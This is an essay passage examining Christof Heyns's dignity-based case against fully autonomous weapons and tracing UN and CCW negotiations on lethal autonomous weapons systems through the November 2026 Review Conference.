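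The Human Rights Council returned to the subject in October 2022, eighteen months after Heyns's death. In resolution 51/22 it asked its Advisory Committee, a body of independent experts, to study the human rights implications of new military technology. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, resolution 80/57, refers to that decision. Heyns had pressed the Council in 2014 and 2016 to stay involved, and the study was something like what he wanted. But by 2016 his main concern was domestic policing, which a study of military technology only partly addresses. At most, the resolution shares an argument with his work.

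Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, came closer to Heyns's argument than Guterres did. Heyns had wanted the High Commissioner's office to convene an expert panel in 2013. On 13 November 2026 Türk said that no machine should ever decide "whether a human being survives or dies", because machines do not understand the value of human life (UN News, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'*, 2026). Heyns had given the same reason in 2017, which Guterres's sentence does not include. Türk also went further than Guterres on the law by asking for a prohibition on all autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice.

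### Dignity and the manner of death

In the 2017 article, Heyns separated the question of whether machines can select targets lawfully from the question of whether they should be allowed to. For the first question, he compared machines with human soldiers in the same situation, since nobody complies perfectly with the law of war. He suggested a kind of Turing test in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell which ones a machine directed. Machines would pass if they consistently matched or beat humans. He then supposed that they had passed, and asked whether it would still be wrong to use them against people whom the law allows soldiers to kill.

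Heyns began with the right to life, which forbids "arbitrary" killing. Following Asaro, he argued that people have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds to it, so they cannot delegate that authority. Whoever programmes or activates a fully autonomous weapon decides in the abstract about people in circumstances that have not yet arisen. He compared this to a mandatory death penalty, where the legislature condemns everyone who meets certain criteria before any judge has heard the case. He also cited a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because this would violate the dignity of the people on board.

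Heyns's deeper reason was dignity: each person is entitled to be treated as a separate and irreplaceable individual, even in war. An algorithm treats its target as a set of digits, and the target cannot appeal to the algorithm's humanity. Heyns told the story of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a crippled American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal, but he escorted it to safety. Normally the law must permit an attack and a human being must also think it warranted. An autonomous weapon removes the second requirement, which is what saved the bomber's crew.

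Heyns called this an African perspective, partly because the African Charter, unlike the European Convention on Human Rights, explicitly states a right to dignity. He also expected rich countries to use such weapons against poorer ones, so people on the poorer side would risk death fighting machines.

Heyns himself reported the obvious objection that it makes no difference to the victim whether a person or a machine launched the missile. Artillery strengthens this objection, because a soldier killed by a shell fired from twenty kilometres away cannot plead with the gunners, who do not know that he exists. Much lawful warfare violates dignity if dignity requires considering each person individually before killing them, and if it does not require this, it is hard to see why using a machine would be an additional wrong.

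Heyns conceded part of this in a footnote. A rocket kills in the same way whoever launches it, so he located the indignity in who decides to kill rather than in the method. He also accepted that most people under attack have no real chance of mercy, but thought it mattered that the chance is never quite zero. If states made fully autonomous weapons legal, everyone who might one day be a target would live knowing they were legal. This argument avoids the point about the dead soldier because the harm is to the living. But it depends on how people would feel, and people who live under shelling may find little comfort in the thought that the gunner has a conscience.

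Heyns had a better reply, based on the dignity of the attacking side. Artillery doesn't undermine it, because a gunner who cannot see his target can still refuse to fire. Heyns believed that societies learn to avoid war partly because people carry the burden of killing home and pass it on to their children. If machines do the killing, people have less of that burden to pass on.

It is hard to say how much of a decision a person has to make. Heyns asked for human deliberation somewhere in the chain of decisions behind an attack, not before every shot. He could even foresee a system meeting this standard when humans only programmed it and had a real opportunity to override it. He thought meaningful human control could include a weapon that enters a building and attacks one commander whom a person has identified, sparing the civilians whom a bomb would have killed. He would give up even such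 a weapon, though, if the risk of misuse elsewhere were high enough. These judgements are sensible but hard to reconcile with his comparison to the mandatory death penalty, because the programmer of a system he would allow also decides in advance. His position then depends on whether the opportunity to override is real, and the argument from dignity offers little help in measuring that.

Heyns accepted that a ban on full autonomy might lead to more deaths, possibly very many. He replied that human rights law already rules out some ways of saving lives, such as unlimited mass surveillance or torturing a prisoner who may know where a bomb is. The comparison with torture is the weaker part of his case. The law forbids torturing the prisoner under any circumstances, but it allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters, so a machine that kills a fighter wrongs him in a comparable way only if the argument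 from dignity is already sound. Those who died because of a ban would also include civilians who never agreed to it.

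## Treaty talks in Geneva and New York from 2021 to November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a Review Conference every five years, and the sixth came nine months after Heyns's death. The Red Cross and several campaign groups wanted it to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. It ended in Geneva on 17 December 2021 with an agreement only to continue discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). Klare's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (2022) noted that the talks had gone on for eight years. Amnesty International blamed Russia and the United States, and wrote that campaigners now thought a separate process might be necessary. Fortune (2021) reported that some people saw the failure as the best opportunity in years for effective action. But no group of states opened treaty negotiations elsewhere, and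 the talks continued in the CCW.

In November 2023 the parties gave their Group of Governmental Experts a more specific mandate, which is reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on a later CCW meeting. The experts were to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so they could draft text without deciding whether it would be binding. They had ten days of meetings a year and were to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. The mandate called for legal, military and technological expertise but did not mention ethics or human rights.

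### Votes in New York

The General Assembly decides by majority, so treaty supporters could pass measures there that a single state would have blocked in Geneva. More than 160 states backed a first resolution in 2023, according to Wolf of Fox News, a figure that matches the First Committee vote. The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which he published in his August 2024 report.

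The Assembly adopted a second resolution on 2 December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. The resolution provided for informal talks in New York the following year among states and non-governmental organisations, as Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024). Officials from 96 countries attended on 12 and 13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch called it the Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons in *UN* (2025). The more than sixty UN members outside the CCW could take part as equals, but the talks were consultations with no power to draft a treaty.

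The 2025 resolution, 80/57, passed the First Committee by 156 votes to 5. It urged the CCW's parties to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations. On 29 October 2026 the committee went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, though the United States had voted for the 2023 resolution. A committee draft becomes a resolution only when the full Assembly adopts it.

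Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the result accurately, but the resolution asked only for "an instrument", so supporting it did not necessarily mean wanting a treaty. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against it, yet European diplomats later named them among the states resisting binding rules. The campaign's count three weeks later, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is a better measure of support for a treaty.

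### The experts' report

Pressure to negotiate grew quickly in Geneva during 2026. At the start of the Group's March session, just over 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft. According to WILPF, the number passed 70 by the end of that week, after a group of African states and others joined them. Heyns had pressed for African states to be involved. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the number had reached 76 by September, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority.

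The Group adopted its report late on 4 September. The following week its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the outcome "a monumental result", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He could present the Group's first agreed set of elements, which describe the weapons, affirm that humanitarian law applies to them, and require human judgement and control. The elements also cover responsibility for the weapons' use and ways to reduce risk.

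Russia, the United States and some others had weakened the text first. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains that states had never agreed on what counts as adequate predictability or control. But Guterres and the Red Cross had appealed in 2023 for a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and such a ban is hard to write without mentioning predictability. The chair pointed out that the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

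Two other cuts affected Heyns's arguments more directly. The drafters narrowed the text from all international law to humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law. They also removed the reference to ethical considerations, which leaves out the question that Heyns thought would remain even if machines obeyed every rule.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. Either schedule would have led to a new CCW protocol, binding on the states that joined it.

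Russia began by disputing who could speak. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia had stopped two annual CCW meetings from adopting their agendas the week before. It wanted to limit observer organisations to a single slot at the end of the day, and to cancel the whole slot if any state complained that they were being political. It was targeting the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected.

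On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Delegates got around the Russian veto by meeting informally, without the observers. These details come from Politico and NPR, as cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

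The fullest account of what happened behind the closed doors is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome, but press reports agree with him about the result. A clear majority backed the 2028 proposal early in the week, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. The text then changed as follows:

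- By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the 2028 proposal stood in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. One suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the language of the 2023 mandate.
- On Friday afternoon a new draft offered negotiations on a "framework protocol". It would mostly specify and codify existing humanitarian law and develop further rules "where appropriate". Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
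- During the night treaty supporters gave up the protocol, first for an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" and then for one with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday the screen showed "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

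The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. The decision does not require the instrument to be legally binding, according to Politico.

The change of verb probably mattered less than the omission of a treaty from the CCW's mandate. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states went on to negotiate one. The CCW's parties now have to agree on what kind of instrument they are writing as well as what it should contain, and any one of them can hold up either decision.

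Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both remarks appear in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nakamitsu's view is reasonable if the decision is compared with the 2023 mandate, since states have moved from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself. The campaign was comparing the decision with what a majority had supported on Monday, and by that standard it had lost nearly everything of value.

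### What the two sides argued

Russia gave its reasons at the preparatory meeting in September. Its delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He also expected such weapons to greatly help compliance with humanitarian law. Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. It thought the new mandate should keep the expert group as a forum for discussion.

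Russia thus shifted the burden of proof from those who wanted the weapons, where Heyns had put it, to those who wanted new rules. Letting each state decide what counts as "human control" also makes it hard to tell whether a state exercises any, because the term could then mean only that somebody switched the weapon on.

When Løvold asked about Schialer's draft, a US State Department spokesman replied that the department does not comment on ongoing negotiations. The United States was already known to prefer voluntary guidelines. The 2025 National Security Strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, and in October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Those plans give the United States an obvious reason to avoid binding limits, but this is an inference from its policy, not an argument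 its diplomats made.

Other reluctant states were more diplomatic. The United Kingdom told the September meeting that the next mandate should command broad support and preserve the consensus on the experts' report. In practice, this position favours the states least willing to compromise. China supported the continuous development of rules and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. Israel had said during the New York talks of May 2025 that it supported multilateral discussions, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. In the final week, France suggested a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a protocol.

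Treaty supporters argued mainly that the talks had taken too long and that states needed clear rules. Austria told the September meeting that after ten years of discussion another mandate to deliberate would settle none of the open issues, and that without common rules each state would interpret the law for itself. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* described the weapons as already in use and spreading, and warned that their users probably will not know who or what they will strike. The weapons' current use partly undercuts Heyns's case for a pause before they existed, but it also makes further delay more harmful.

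### Whether to leave the CCW

Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has gone from an aspiration to a requirement, which gives "disproportionate leverage" to anyone willing to withhold agreement. On the last night in November, for example, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Russia could accept having no decision, since that meant there would be no new rules.

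Russia did eventually agree to something. It had said in September that the CCW was the best platform for the subject and that moving it to another forum would be counterproductive. A complete failure would have encouraged states to make that move, so the threat of it may influence Russia more than another round of concessions would.

States can negotiate a treaty outside the Review Conference in two ways. The General Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, or a group of willing states can negotiate on its own, as states did for the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare such a "parallel process" two days before the conference opened. In August, Guterres and Spoljaric had still described the conference as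 "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to PBS.

The usual objection to a treaty made elsewhere is that it would lack the states whose weapons matter most. Anderson and Waxman raised the same objection to Heyns's moratorium in 2013, and events since then mostly support them. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine treaty, and five European states near Russia, including Poland and Finland, have withdrawn from it. Autonomy is also easier to hide than a mine, because a supervised weapon and an unsupervised one may differ only in their software.

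A CCW protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so Russia and the United States could let others adopt one and stay out themselves. They would probably stay out of a separate treaty too, but the CCW also lets them decide what everyone else may agree to. Its advantage is the chance that they will follow rules they helped to write, and after November that chance looks small. It seems more important whether countries such as France and Germany, which have arms industries and supported some kind of instrument, would take part in negotiations elsewhere. If they did, a separate treaty could influence what European companies build and sell, rather than mostly binding states that were not going to build the weapons anyway.

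### Human rights and the choice of forum

In his chapter in the memorial volume, Thompson Chengeta asks whether the CCW is the right forum. One reason for doubt, unrelated to voting, is the "protection gap" in domestic policing that Heyns described in his reports. The November decision leaves that gap open because it places the future instrument under humanitarian law, so even a strict protocol might let a police force use a machine that an army could not. A treaty negotiated under the General Assembly could cover both military and police use, if its members wanted that.

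Few of them are asking for it in these terms. Russia, the United Kingdom, Austria and China mentioned neither Heyns nor human rights when they discussed the experts' report in September. Volker Türk made the human rights argument from outside the negotiations when he called for binding rules three days before the conference. Heyns's argument about responsibility has had more success, perhaps because it fits easily into the law of war. The experts' elements include measures on accountability, and Stanciuc took the headline on the outcome from a remark that nobody can hold a machine accountable. Heyns had made that point in 2013, but so many people were making it by 2026 that the remark isn't evidence of his influence.
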